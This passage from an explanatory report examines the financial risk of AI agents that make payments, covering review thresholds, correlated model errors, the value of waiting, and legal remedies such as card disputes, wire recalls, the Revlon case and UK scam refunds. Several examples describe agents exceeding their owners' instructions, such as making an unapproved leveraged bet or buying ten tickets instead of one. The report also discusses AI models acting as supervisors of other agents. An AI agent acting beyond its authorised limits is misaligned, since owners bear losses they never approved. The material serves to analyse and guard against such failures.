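$$L > \frac{c}{p \times s \times (1-R)}$$

At the same error rate of one in 1,000, a $2 review that catches 80% of errors is worth its cost for payments above $2,500 if there is no undo path. With a recovery rate of 0.81, that threshold rises to about $13,200. The owner should therefore review a $5,000 invoice if the agent pays it irreversibly, but not if the agent uses a method with that recovery rate.

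Because the owner can review payments, finality often multiplies the owner's expected cost by less than 5.3. The table gives that cost per payment, including the $2 review fee where a review is worthwhile.

| Payment | With an undo path | Without an undo path | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $0.19, no review | $1.00, no review | 5.3 |
| $5,000 | $0.95, no review | $3.00, review | 3.2 |
| $10,000 | $1.90, no review | $4.00, review | 2.1 |
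| $150,000 | $7.70, review | $32.00, review | 4.2 |

For medium-sized payments, a cheap review provides much of the protection that an undo path would. For very large payments, most of the cost comes from the 20% of errors that reviewers miss, and the ratio rises back towards 5.3.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) reaches the same rule without the algebra: the harder an action is to repair, the more evidence and independent review it should get beforehand. The AI company Anthropic applies a simple version in its coding agent, Claude Code, which can use read-only file tools without asking permission. To estimate the values in such a model, Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, suggest logging an agent's actions for a week and recording which were harmful and which a person had reviewed. A week is too short to measure rare errors,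 though. An agent that makes 500 payments a week and errs on average once in 1,000 payments will make no errors in about 60% of weeks.

The assumption that reviewers catch 80% of errors may be generous. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) tested AI models as supervisors of other agents that did back-office work for a simulated online retailer. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or a cancelled order, the supervisor could allow or replace it. In a separate test, models saw the whole record of a failed task, knew that it had failed, and could change any one step. The best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51 percentage points over letting the agent try again from the same step. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the strongest at this, did 14.5 points worse when it supervised the same tasks live. Canale and Soulis chose tasks that the agents failed repeatedly, and one action had to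 fix the whole task, so a reviewer who only has to block a $100 payment for a $10 file should do better.

Human reviewers may also become less careful with practice. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second, and their comments per review fell by 22% between the first tenth and the last. Improvements in the agents' code could justify some of the extra approvals, but the study did not measure code quality directly. However, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study in which 36 people overseeing a coding agent felt confident while missing hidden defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of a particular fault.

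If reviewers catch 40% of errors instead of 80%, the threshold without an undo path doubles to $5,000. The owner should then review fewer payments, and reviewers will miss three times as many errors in the payments they still check.

### Repetition and ruin

Two agents can have the same expected loss but very different chances of emptying the wallet. An agent that wastes 50 cents on every payment has the same expected loss per payment as an agent with a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing a $5,000 wallet each time it pays. Over 10,000 payments, the second agent has about a 63% chance of emptying the wallet at least once (1 − 0.9999^10,000).

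Suppose an undo path recovers the whole balance 81% of the time and otherwise recovers nothing. The chance of a permanent loss over 10,000 payments then falls from 63% to 17%. Over 100,000 payments, it is 85% with the undo path and more than 99.99% without it. An undo path therefore tends to delay a permanent loss, but a very active agent also needs a lower error rate. To keep the risk below 1% over 10,000 irreversible payments, each payment must have only about a one-in-a-million chance of emptying the wallet.

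These figures are based on a constant risk and independent payments. An owner who fixes a fault after a near miss will do better, and an agent that moves on to unfamiliar tasks may do worse. "Ruin" is also less serious when the wallet is small, since a company can refill a wallet that holds 1% of its cash. The risk is more worrying when the wallet holds most of the owner's money, or when the agent can cause harm that no refill will repair.

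### Fast agents and shared mistakes

An agent can repeat a mistake many times before anyone notices. Suppose a fault in the freight company's agent adds a zero to every $10 payment, losing $90 each time. An employee who made 20 such payments a day would lose $1,800 before a daily check. An agent that pays once a minute would lose $129,600. A daily spending cap would reduce this loss, and so would an undo path if the owner could still recover the earliest payments at the daily check. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that the strain on human reviewers compounds as the number of agents grows.

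Many owners may also use the same model. If 1,000 agents each make a $1,000 payment and err independently once in 1,000 times, about one will lose money. If they would all misread the same web page in the same way, there may instead be a one-in-1,000 chance that every agent errs at once. The expected total loss is $1,000 in both cases, but in the second it comes from a small chance of losing $1 million. That matters to a company that runs all 1,000 agents or an insurer that covers them.

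Experiments on question answering suggest that AI models do share many mistakes. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had groups of agents bet on the answers to questions that target common misconceptions. The errors of agents built on the same model had a correlation ρ of about 0.70, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. The number of independent forecasters that *N* such agents are worth is

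$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

which makes ten agents worth about 1.4. Mixing different models lowered the correlation to 0.40 and raised the figure to 2.2.

The same correlations would make a second signature less effective. If two checkers each miss 10% of errors, both would miss 1% of errors if their misses were independent, 4.6% with a correlation of 0.40, and 7.3% with a correlation of 0.70. Begin and colleagues mostly tested small models, but *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models also tend to make similar mistakes.

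*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher correlations, of 0.74 to 0.82, between models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. These figures probably overstate how similar the models are, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. None of these experiments involved payments. A seller's misleading page could well fool many agents at once, but a random decimal-point error is less likely to affect many of them.

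### When the owner's loss is someone else's gain

When the freight company overpays by $90, the recipient gains $90, so society as a whole loses only the time and money people spend sorting out the mistake. The expected-loss formula counts only the owner's losses, which could rise fivefold with almost no increase in total losses.

An undo path may shift the loss from an error to someone else. If a company's agent buys data for the wrong port and the company recovers its money through a chargeback, the seller may bear the loss despite having delivered what the agent ordered. Even money sent to an address that nobody controls may not be a total loss to society. If the money is a stablecoin, the issuer keeps the dollars that back it and no longer has to pay them out.

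Other losses leave society as a whole worse off. A ship might end up in a queue because of data for the wrong port. Fraudsters work to set up fake sellers because the payments they receive are hard to reverse, and a reliable undo path would make that work less profitable. Disputes, including the false ones that merchants complain about, also have a social cost.

An undo path can also make owners less careful, because they bear only part of the cost of their agents' mistakes. In the table, the owner reviews a $10,000 payment only if it is final, so the error rate is one in 5,000 for final payments and one in 1,000 for reversible ones. The developers of Coinvisor, the investment chatbot, showed this kind of caution when they left out trading.

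Finality can make an owner more careful than is worthwhile for society. On a $10,000 payment, the $2 review prevents an average of $8 in mistaken transfers. If only a tenth of that would have been a real loss to society, the review costs $2 to save 80 cents. If half would have been a real loss, the review saves society $4, but an owner with an undo path would skip it because it would save them only $1.52.

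One way to balance these effects is to make the loss fall on whoever can prevent the error most cheaply. If an agent adds an extra zero to a payment, that is usually the owner, who chose the agent and could have capped its spending, while the seller is responsible for a misleading description. *Private Disordering*, a law article on card fraud, defends the US federal caps on what consumers pay for unauthorised transactions and argues that card networks should not be able to restrict merchants' pricing in ways that hide the cost of fraud. If sellers could charge less for final payments, owners would have to decide whether the right to reverse a payment was worth its price.

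### The value of waiting

Economists studied irreversible choices long before AI agents existed. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) considered whether to develop a wild area when the benefits of preserving it were uncertain. Development is permanent, but a decision to preserve can be changed later, so preservation has an extra benefit if people may learn more in the meantime. This benefit is now known as quasi-option value. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) examined plans for a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often, even if they don't mind risk.

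Suppose the freight company's agent can buy a year of port data for $1,000. The data will be worth $1,500 if the company opens a new route, which has a 60% chance, and $400 if it doesn't. Buying now has an expected profit of 0.6 × $1,500 + 0.4 × $400 − $1,000, or $60. But the company will decide on the route next week, and waiting until then would cost $20 in lost use of the data. If the agent waits and buys only if the route goes ahead, the expected profit is 0.6 × ($1,500 − $1,000 − $20), or $288.

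If the seller offered a full refund within a week, the agent could buy now and return the data if the company dropped the route, for an expected profit of $300. The right to a refund adds $240 if the agent has to buy immediately, but only $12 if it can wait. An undo path is most valuable to an agent that cannot delay, such as one that has to add collateral to a loan before the lender sells its tokens.

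*Metis AI* (2026) applies this literature to AI and argues that ordinary expected-value calculations undervalue flexibility because they assume a one-off decision. The remedy is to include waiting among the agent's options, as in the example. The agent would still be maximising expected value.

The argument depends on useful information arriving before the agent has to commit. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) proves that, in AI planning, leaving room to change course helps only if the agent observes something that changes its best next step before the irreversible outcome. A delay alone therefore won't fix the extra zero, because the agent is confident and has no reason to look again. The delay helps only if the owner or another program checks the payment in that time.

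*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) points out that when a user can correct an assistant's action, the assistant learns from the correction what the user wanted, but it may learn nothing from an action that ends the task. An agent that can only make irreversible payments can get part of this benefit by sending a new seller $1 before it sends $10,000.

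The original results also covered fairly simple choices, such as whether to build a road. When the decision is how much to invest and the benefits are not proportional to the amount, uncertainty doesn't always favour holding back. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised. But it can fail if the decision-maker is very unwilling to trade benefits now for benefits later.

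### Learning when to ask for help

*Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that agents should sometimes decline to act when they are unsure, because an early irreversible step limits every later correction. But an agent that stops too often is not very useful. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied mathematically how rarely an agent can ask for help and still be safe.

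In the paper's model, the agent faces a long series of situations. In each one it either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, defined as any irreparable harm. The probability of avoiding catastrophe through the whole series is the product of these probabilities, as in the wallet example. The agent never finds out how risky its actions were, so it can learn only from the mentor.

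The first result is that, in the worst case, an agent that asks its mentor for help in a shrinking share of situations is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor could have avoided one with certainty. The proof divides the possible situations into many groups, where asking about one group reveals nothing about the others. An agent that rarely asks must guess in most groups, and it will guess wrong a fixed share of the time. Each wrong guess adds only a tiny risk, but over enough rounds the chance of avoiding a catastrophe approaches zero.

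The agent's prospects improve if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern that a standard learning algorithm could learn when mistakes are harmless. The agent can then follow what it has learned in familiar situations and ask the mentor in unfamiliar ones. Plaut and colleagues proved that, as the series of situations gets longer, the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's, and the share of situations in which it asks falls towards zero.

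The guarantee holds only if the agent knows the general class of policies to which the mentor's belongs, a mentor is always available, and an action the mentor chose in one situation is nearly as safe in similar ones. The agent is also only about as safe as its mentor, so the guarantee offers little protection if the mentor is a careless reviewer.

For payments, the results support asking about a new seller and paying a familiar one without asking. But the agent has to measure similarity in the right way. A misspelt domain name looks almost the same as the genuine one but leads to a different recipient, so a system that accepts similar spellings would miss the danger, while one that requires an exact match would ask for help. The agent can also catch the extra zero easily if it compares the amount with earlier payments to the same seller, but not if it checks only the seller's name.

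An agent can avoid catastrophe by never paying anyone, but then it isn't useful. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extended the guarantee to agents that must also earn rewards. They say their algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because it must detect unfamiliar situations perfectly. The agent may also need to ask a very large number of questions. If each payment takes ten numbers to describe, the upper bound for a million payments is on the order of 530,000 questions, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. They expect that an agent could ask far fewer if it started with a record of earlier decisions, which many companies already have in the payments their staff have approved.

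## Chargebacks, bank recalls and fraud refunds

The 81% recovery rate in the earlier examples was an assumption. An owner's real chance of getting money back depends on how the agent paid and what went wrong. Most rights to reverse a payment cover theft, fraud and sellers who don't deliver, and payers get much less help with their own mistakes.

### Disputing a card payment

Regulation Z, the US federal rule on consumer credit, lets credit cardholders challenge a charge if someone used the card without permission or the seller did not deliver what it sold.

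If a thief uses the card, the cardholder owes at most $50, or nothing if the thief used only the card number online, according to *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*, a rule published with official comments by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). The protection applies when the user had no "actual, implied, or apparent authority" to use the card and the cardholder got no benefit from the purchase. Apparent authority exists when the cardholder's own conduct makes it reasonable for others to think the user has permission. Company cards have this protection too, although a company with ten or more employee cards from one issuer can agree to different terms.

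The right to dispute what the seller delivered is broader. Under the CFPB's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution*, billing errors include late delivery, the wrong quantity and goods that differ from what the seller agreed to supply, but not complaints about the quality of something the consumer has accepted. The consumer must write to the card issuer within 60 days of the first statement showing the charge. The issuer has two billing cycles, or 90 days at most, to investigate and decide. The consumer can withhold the disputed amount in the meantime. An issuer that doesn't follow the procedure in time generally has to credit that amount.

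Consumers can also refuse to pay the issuer for most of the reasons that would let them refuse to pay the seller. This right has no 60-day limit, but they must first try to resolve the problem with the seller. The purchase must normally exceed $50 and have taken place in their home state or within 100 miles of their address. They can withhold only what they still owe on the purchase.

The card issuer decides the claim but rarely bears the loss. According to *The Next AI Frontier*, a 2025 analysis by the US law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the issuer first repays the cardholder. For an unauthorised charge, the issuer can then use the card network's chargeback process to pass the loss to the merchant's bank, which passes it to the merchant, unless the merchant can show that the cardholder authorised the payment.

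A separate rule, Regulation E, covers debit cards and other electronic transfers from consumer accounts. Benton (2025) explains in *Error Resolution Procedures Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E* that customers again have 60 days from the statement to report an error, but can do so by phone. The bank has ten business days to investigate. It can take 45 days if it credits the customer's account in the meantime, or 90 days for a debit card purchase at a till. If the customer says the payment was unauthorised, the bank has to prove that it was authorised.

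How much the customer can lose depends on how quickly they report the problem. *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* (Benton, 2025) sets out the limits for a lost or stolen card. The customer is liable for up to $50 if they report the loss within two business days of discovering it, and up to $500 if they report it later. If they haven't reported anything within 60 days of the statement, there is no limit on their liability for later losses that a report would have prevented.

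An owner who checks an agent's spending once a month would meet the 60-day deadlines, so cards protect inattentive owners better than blockchain payments do. But Regulation E covers only accounts used mainly for personal, family or household purposes, and the billing-error procedure is also only for consumers. The freight company would therefore have to rely on the card network's rules and its own contract with the bank.

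### Recalling a bank transfer

If the freight company paid by wire, its rights would come from Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that every US state has adopted. New York's version of the recall rule is in *Cancellation and Amendment of Payment Order* (New York State Senate, 2025).

Until a bank accepts a payment order, the sender can cancel the order by notifying the bank in time for it to act. After acceptance, a recall normally needs the bank's consent, unless the payment system's rules allow one without it. Once the recipient's bank has accepted the order, the sender must also show that the order was unauthorised or that, by mistake, it duplicated an earlier payment, paid somebody who was not entitled to the money, or paid more than the recipient was entitled to.

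These grounds closely fit agents' errors, such as paying again after seeing no confirmation, paying a fraudster who uses a misspelt domain name, or adding a zero to the amount. They apply equally to mistakes by employees and by software. The rule would not help the freight company if its agent bought data for the wrong port, because the seller would be entitled to the price.

The sender has a right to request a recall but no right to be repaid. If the banks agree to a recall, the recipient's bank can take the money back from its customer only as far as the law on mistaken payments allows. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the sender must also cover the bank's losses and expenses from the attempt, including reasonable lawyers' fees, even if it fails. Those expenses could easily exceed a $90 overpayment.

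### Citibank and the Revlon loan

A sender whose recall fails can still sue the recipient, as Citibank did after a mistaken payment on August 11, 2020. Citibank was administering a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon and meant to send the lenders $7.8 million in interest. Instead it wired them more than $900 million of its own money, the entire outstanding principal, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor (2022). Some lenders returned their share, but others kept about $500 million.

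The lenders who kept the money relied on the "discharge for value" exception, which lets a creditor keep a mistaken payment of a debt if the creditor did not know about the mistake and had not used misrepresentation to bring it about. New York's highest court had applied the exception in *Banque Worms*, after a bank repaid a client's loan by mistake. In *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2021), the trial court in the Southern District of New York ruled for the lenders, accepting their evidence that they had thought Revlon was deliberately repaying the loan early.

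Citibank won its appeal in September 2022. Dickinson Law's *"Bank Error in Your Favor" Only Works in Monopoly* (2022) describes the "red flags" that should have warned the lenders. Revlon's debt was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar because so many people suspected the company was insolvent, yet it appeared to be repaying the debt in full. The law firm Loeb & Loeb (2022) explains that recipients cannot use the exception if the facts they know should have led them to inquire. In *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), the Second Circuit also found that the exception did not apply because Revlon's loan was not yet due, and contrasted this with *Banque Worms*, where the borrower already had to repay.

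Judge Park, concurring in *In re: Citibank* (2022), treated the lenders' defence as a narrow exception. When people receive money by mistake, Park wrote, "the law usually requires them to give it back".

The recipient of a final wire can therefore have the same duty to repay as the recipient of a mistaken blockchain payment. But Citibank knew who had its money, the recipients were investment firms it could sue in New York, and $500 million justified two years of litigation. An owner whose agent overpays an unknown address by $90 may have an equally good legal claim but no practical way to pursue it.

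Vinson & Elkins, a law firm, reports that after the trial ruling, and before the appeal was decided, lenders added "erroneous payment" clauses to standard loan agreements. These clauses, which became known as "Revlon blockers", require recipients to return payments sent by mistake. An AI agent's owner could ask for a similar clause from any supplier the agent pays regularly, whatever the payment method.

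The Revlon case does not show how often money sent by honest mistake is recovered. Dickinson Law counts five publicly reported mistaken wires since 2014 that were each worth hundreds of millions of dollars, but the count excludes smaller errors and gives no recovery rate. The data on fraud are much better.

### What the FBI freezes

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center collects reports from fraud victims in the United States. If a case meets the center's criteria, staff ask the recipient's bank to freeze the account. They can also follow money that has moved to a second bank. In 2025 they handled 3,900 incidents this way, involving $1.16 billion, and banks froze $679 million, or 58%, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report*.

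The share of money frozen was higher for transfers within the United States. The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* reports that banks froze $507 million of $833 million, or 61%. Subtracting these cases from the total leaves 326 international incidents, in which banks froze about 52% of the money.

The 61% that the FBI calls a "recovery rate" counts frozen money, which has not necessarily been returned to the victims. In a case the FBI handled in August 2025, for example, home buyers had wired more than $449,000 to a fraudster impersonating their lawyers. The real lawyers had contacted the recipient's bank without success. After the FBI stepped in, the bank confirmed that the full amount was still in the account and on hold.

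These cases are also a small and unusual selection, about 0.4% of the roughly one million complaints the centre received in 2025. The average amount at stake was almost $300,000, compared with an average loss of $20,699 across all complaints. The frozen money was about 3% of the $20.9 billion in total losses that victims reported. More than half of those losses involved cryptocurrency, which a bank often cannot freeze, but the frozen money was still only about 7% of the remaining losses.

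Neither 7% nor 58% is a good estimate of how much banks recover. The 7% figure excludes money banks got back without the FBI, and the 58% figure covers only cases the FBI chose to pursue.

Money sent by mistake could be easier or harder to recover than money lost to fraud. A thief tries to empty the account quickly, and the FBI describes account takeovers that involve 50 or more simultaneous transfers to different accounts. An honest recipient may send the money back, but the FBI's process is for fraud, so an owner whose agent overpaid a stranger by mistake would have to recover the money without it.

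### Compulsory refunds in the UK

Since October 2024, British banks have had to compensate many victims of authorised push payment (APP) scams, even if nobody recovers the money. In these scams, a fraudster deceives someone into sending a bank transfer. The rule protects individuals, very small businesses and small charities.

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) sets out the terms of the reimbursement rule for authorised push payment (APP) scams. Victims must tell their bank within 13 months. The bank decides the claim and can refuse if the customer was not careful enough, for example by disregarding a warning. Otherwise it must repay up to £85,000 but can deduct an excess of up to £100. The victim's bank and the recipient's bank split the cost equally. The rule does not cover payments to crypto exchanges or disputes with genuine sellers over what they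 delivered.

The share of losses that victims get back depends on which losses are counted. According to the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR), banks repaid £316 million in the 18 months to March 2026, or 88% of the money lost. That percentage covers only claims that qualified for a refund, about 301,500 of the 438,300 that customers made. Frontier Economics, a consultancy that evaluated the refund rule for the PSR, also counted scams outside the rule and found that banks repaid 65% of losses by value, up from 54% before the rule. The rate ranged from 21% to 94% across firms, partly because they recorded scams differently. Without refunds, victims' losses would be about eight times as large if the recovery rate is 88%, but less than three times as large if it is 65%.

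Even the 65% leaves out victims who had not yet reported a scam. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, objects that the evaluation undercounts scams that people are slow to notice. Victims of romance scams, for instance, make an average of 9.7 payments before they realise what is happening. In a 2025 survey for the PSR, which counted people instead of pounds, about two in five victims said they had received a full refund and more than a third said they had received nothing. Around half of those without a refund had never asked for one.

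The refund rule also seems to have prevented fraud. Frontier Economics found that the value of scams fell by about 21% from its 2023 level, or £73 million a year, with the largest falls at firms that had the highest fraud rates. Receiving banks now share the cost of refunds, so they have more reason to look for accounts that fraudsters use. The total refund bill did not change, because the fall in fraud offset the higher refund rate. Banks spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration, so the net benefit was £17 million to £29 million a year.

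The size of this effect is uncertain. The rule applied to the whole market at once, so Frontier Economics had no unaffected banks for comparison. Some fraud may also have moved to payments outside the rule, and the data cover only the first year.

Banks rejected only 3% of claims because the customer had not taken enough care, and the PSR found no sign that people had become significantly less cautious. These findings may not apply to agents, because only 24% of consumers knew about the policy. People who have not heard of a refund are unlikely to take more risks because of it, whereas companies that sell or run payment agents would probably know the rules well and could take them into account when deciding how much checking to pay for.

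### Did the owner authorise the agent's payment?

Lichtenberg (2026), in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, imagines an agent that has to convert $10,000 into Canadian dollars. It misreads the parameters, makes a leveraged bet that its owner never approved and loses the money. According to Lichtenberg, a group of researchers argues that nobody currently has to repay the owner.

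US payment law gives little support to an owner in this position who argues that the payment was unauthorised. Under the official comments on Regulation Z, if a cardholder gives a card to a relative or colleague who then spends more than the cardholder allowed, the cardholder is liable for the excess unless the cardholder had already told the issuer that the person no longer had permission.

Regulation E has a similar exception for debit cards and bank transfers. The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* explains that a payment does not count as unauthorised if the customer gave the payer the card, code or other means of access to the account. Here too, the customer can withdraw permission by telling the bank, but this protects only against later payments.

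*Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a 2026 analysis by the law firm Goodwin, concludes that it is largely settled whether owners or their banks are responsible for an agent's payments. People who give their credentials to a third party, "human or AI", are responsible for what follows unless they have told the bank to stop or the bank has breached its own security procedures. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine is more cautious, noting that courts have not yet applied general agency law to autonomous AI systems and that a dispute would first have to settle whether the agent had acted within the authority its owner gave it.

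Goodwin's reading is more convincing for claims against a bank. If an AI agent is only a tool, the owner made the payment with it, and the payment is even harder to call unauthorised. This weakens an owner's possible objection that the rules concern people who exceed their authority and that an AI agent is not a person.

Companies have a similar problem with wire transfers. A company and its bank can agree on a security procedure, such as a code or a digital signature. Goodwin explains that if the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the company is generally bound by the payment even if nobody authorised it. An agent with valid credentials will pass this check even if the amount is wrong, as it would on a blockchain, but the company can still ask its bank to recall the wire.

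Refund rules may not protect an owner whose agent falls for a fraud. Regulation E protects a customer who is tricked into revealing a password that a thief then uses, even if the customer was careless. But if a fraudster persuades an agent to pay, the bank will probably treat the payment as authorised because the owner willingly gave the agent access. The UK rule was written for authorised payments induced by fraud, but it refers to a consumer who has been deceived, and it is unclear whether deceiving the consumer's software would be enough.

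Owners have a better chance of a refund if they dispute the purchase rather than the payment. A consumer whose agent bought an empty data file can dispute the charge because the seller did not deliver what it agreed to. Goodwin expects some owners who dislike an agent's choice to present it as a failed delivery, which would add to the false disputes that merchants already report. In practice, the merchant would bear the loss.

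The table applies these rules to the kinds of mistakes the freight company's agent could make, but with an individual consumer as the owner. The entries are predictions because the rules are largely untested on AI agents.

| Agent's mistake | US credit card dispute | US wire recall | UK scam refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders ten times too much | Unlikely: the agent had access to the card | Unlikely: the seller is owed the price | No: nobody deceived the payer |
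| Pays $100 on a $10 bill | Possible, if the seller charged more than it had agreed | Possible, if the bank agrees | No: nobody deceived the payer |
| Pays twice for one order | Possible, if the seller delivered only once | Possible, if the bank agrees | No: nobody deceived the payer |
| Pays a fraudster with a misspelt domain name | Likely, if nothing arrives | Possible, if the bank agrees and the money is still there | Uncertain: the fraudster deceived software |
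| Buys data for the wrong port | Unlikely: the seller delivered the order | Unlikely: the seller is owed the price | No: nobody deceived the payer |

Cards also make some errors less likely. The seller normally enters the amount of a card payment, so an agent is less likely to pay $100 on a $10 bill by mistake than when it enters the amount of a transfer itself.

### Claims against the company that runs the agent

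If the bank won't pay, the owner may have a claim against the company that provides the agent. Goodwin considers such claims the greater legal risk, because payment law does not specify who bears the loss when an agent goes beyond its instructions. Courts would have to examine what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist.

Instructions always leave something out. In Goodwin's example, an agent books a flight that meets every condition the traveller set, but allows only one hour to change planes, clear customs and check the bags in again. The traveller could argue that a usable ticket was an obvious condition. The provider could reply that the traveller never mentioned connection times.

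Better records would settle some of these disputes. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, Google's Agent Payments Protocol stores a signed record of the user's instructions and another of the specific purchase. Visa requires companies that offer agent payments to check the user's instructions, enforce the limits the user has set and keep records of each transaction. If the user asked for one ticket and the agent bought ten, the records would support a claim against the provider. They would not help the traveller with the one-hour connection, because they would not include a minimum connection time.

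Another possible remedy is section 10(2) of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that 49 US states have enacted. It lets an individual avoid the effect of a mistake made while dealing with someone else's automated system if that system gave no opportunity to prevent or correct the error, and the parties cannot waive this right by contract. The individual must report the mistake promptly, take reasonable steps to return anything received, and not have benefited from it.

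In *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, a 2025 article published by Stanford Law School, Stern and Greenwood read this section as a powerful protection for people who use AI shopping assistants. For example, they argue that a customer whose assistant bought 100 self-heating mugs instead of one could reverse the purchase if the assistant had given them no way to prevent or correct the error. They acknowledge that the legal effects are complex and largely untested.

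The section's wording is narrower than their reading, because it covers errors by the individual but not by the individual's own agent. Someone who types 100 instead of 1 into a shop's automated checkout, and gets no chance to confirm the order, has a good case. Someone who correctly asks an assistant for one mug has made no error if the assistant orders 100. The assistant may count as someone else's system because another company runs it, but the section still requires a mistake by the individual. The freight company probably could not use the section, since it is not an individual.

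Stern and Greenwood recommend that providers let customers review and correct purchases before they become final. This would help under any reading of the law, because a customer who has seen an order and let it proceed can hardly call it a mistake. They also ask whether any purchase by an agent should count as final before the user has had a chance to review it. If none did, people would lose much of the convenience of having an agent.

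Ordinary contract law may help when the Act does not. Stern and Greenwood explain that a party can be released from a contract if it was mistaken about a basic assumption, the mistake had a material effect that harmed that party, and it had not accepted the risk of such a mistake. In addition, either the other side must have had reason to know about the mistake, or the contract must be so one-sided that enforcing it would be unconscionable. In their example, an agent books a trip to Paris, France, for a customer who needs to attend a conference in Paris, Texas. The hotel would normally have no reason to suspect an error, but it might if the agent had left a note mentioning the conference in Texas.

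As in the Revlon case, whether the payer can recover the money depends largely on what the recipient should have noticed. A seller that quotes $10 and receives $100 can see the mistake. But if the freight company's agent orders data for the wrong port and pays the correct price, the seller has no way to tell, so the company would probably have to bear the loss whether the agent paid by card, wire or blockchain.

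## Cancelled trades and the market errors that stand

An agent that trades shares can lose money even when nobody has cheated it and it receives exactly what it ordered, so chargebacks and recalls are of little use to its owner. Stock markets have their own remedy, the trade bust, in which an exchange or regulator cancels a trade after it has taken place. This fully reverses the trade, so the buyer no longer has to pay and the seller no longer has to deliver. US exchanges have cancelled thousands of trades in a day, but cancellation is not available to a trader who makes a mistake at a normal price.

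### The price test

US exchanges can cancel trades that are "clearly erroneous". FINRA, the US brokers' self-regulatory body, applies a similar rule to off-exchange share trades. Under FINRA's *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities*, an officer compares the trade's price with a reference price, normally the last sale reported anywhere in the US market before the trade. The trade is clearly erroneous if the difference reaches a set percentage.

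| Reference price or event | Regular hours, for securities without price bands | Outside regular hours |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $25 | 10% | 20% |
| Over $25, up to $50 | 5% | 10% |
| Over $50 | 3% | 6% |
| 5 to 19 securities within five minutes | 10% | 10% |
| 20 or more securities within five minutes | 30% | 30% |

In the largest events, FINRA and the exchanges agree on a review period and cancel every trade in it that was priced at least 30% away from the reference price. The rule's stated reason for the separate treatment is that the market may need "immediate finality" when so many trades are in doubt.

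The test does not depend on what the trader meant to do. Suppose an owner tells an agent to buy 1,000 shares at about $40 and it buys 10,000. If the price barely moves, all the trades are valid, and the owner's only remedy is to sell the extra 9,000 shares. If the price has fallen 1% by then, the owner loses $3,600. A fault in a broker's software can matter under FINRA's rule, but only if it leads to a trade outside the permitted price range.

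Traders on the NYSE group of exchanges also have to request a review within 30 minutes of the trade, giving the price, the number of shares and their reasons for thinking the trade was an error. Officers can act without a request, and under FINRA's rule they generally do so within 30 minutes of learning about the trade. An owner who checks an agent's trades once a day would miss the deadline for a request, whereas a consumer has 60 days to dispute a card payment.

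Since October 2022, most trades in regular hours, from 9:30 a.m. to 4 p.m., have not been open to review. NYSE Arca, one of the exchanges, explained in a Federal Register notice (2022) that automatic price bands already stop shares from trading far from their recent price, and that preventing a bad trade could be better than cancelling it. Trades inside the bands therefore generally stand. Officers can still review a trade if no bands applied to it, if a fault in the exchange's systems let it through outside the bands, or in some cases if the bands were based on a wrong reference price. In one of NYSE Arca's examples, a share that last traded at $20 opens on a new exchange at $0.20 because somebody entered an order wrongly. The exchange can then use $20 as the reference price and cancel trades too far from it.

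### Price bands and trading halts

The bands follow the average price over the previous five minutes. Most large companies' shares can trade up to 5% above or below that average, and most smaller companies' shares up to 10%. If a large company's shares have averaged $25, they can trade between $23.75 and $26.25. The percentages come from the LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), written by the exchanges and FINRA, which run the system together.

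When the best bid reaches the upper band, or the best offer reaches the lower one, traders have 15 seconds to fill or cancel those orders. Otherwise trading in that share stops for five minutes. In 2025 shares hit a band in this way 97,195 times, and 10,763 halts followed.

A halt gives people time to notice that an agent has gone wrong, but five minutes is short for an owner who isn't watching. The bands also move with the price, so an agent's buying could push a share up by 4% every five minutes without ever reaching a 5% band. After 45 minutes, the price would be 42% higher.

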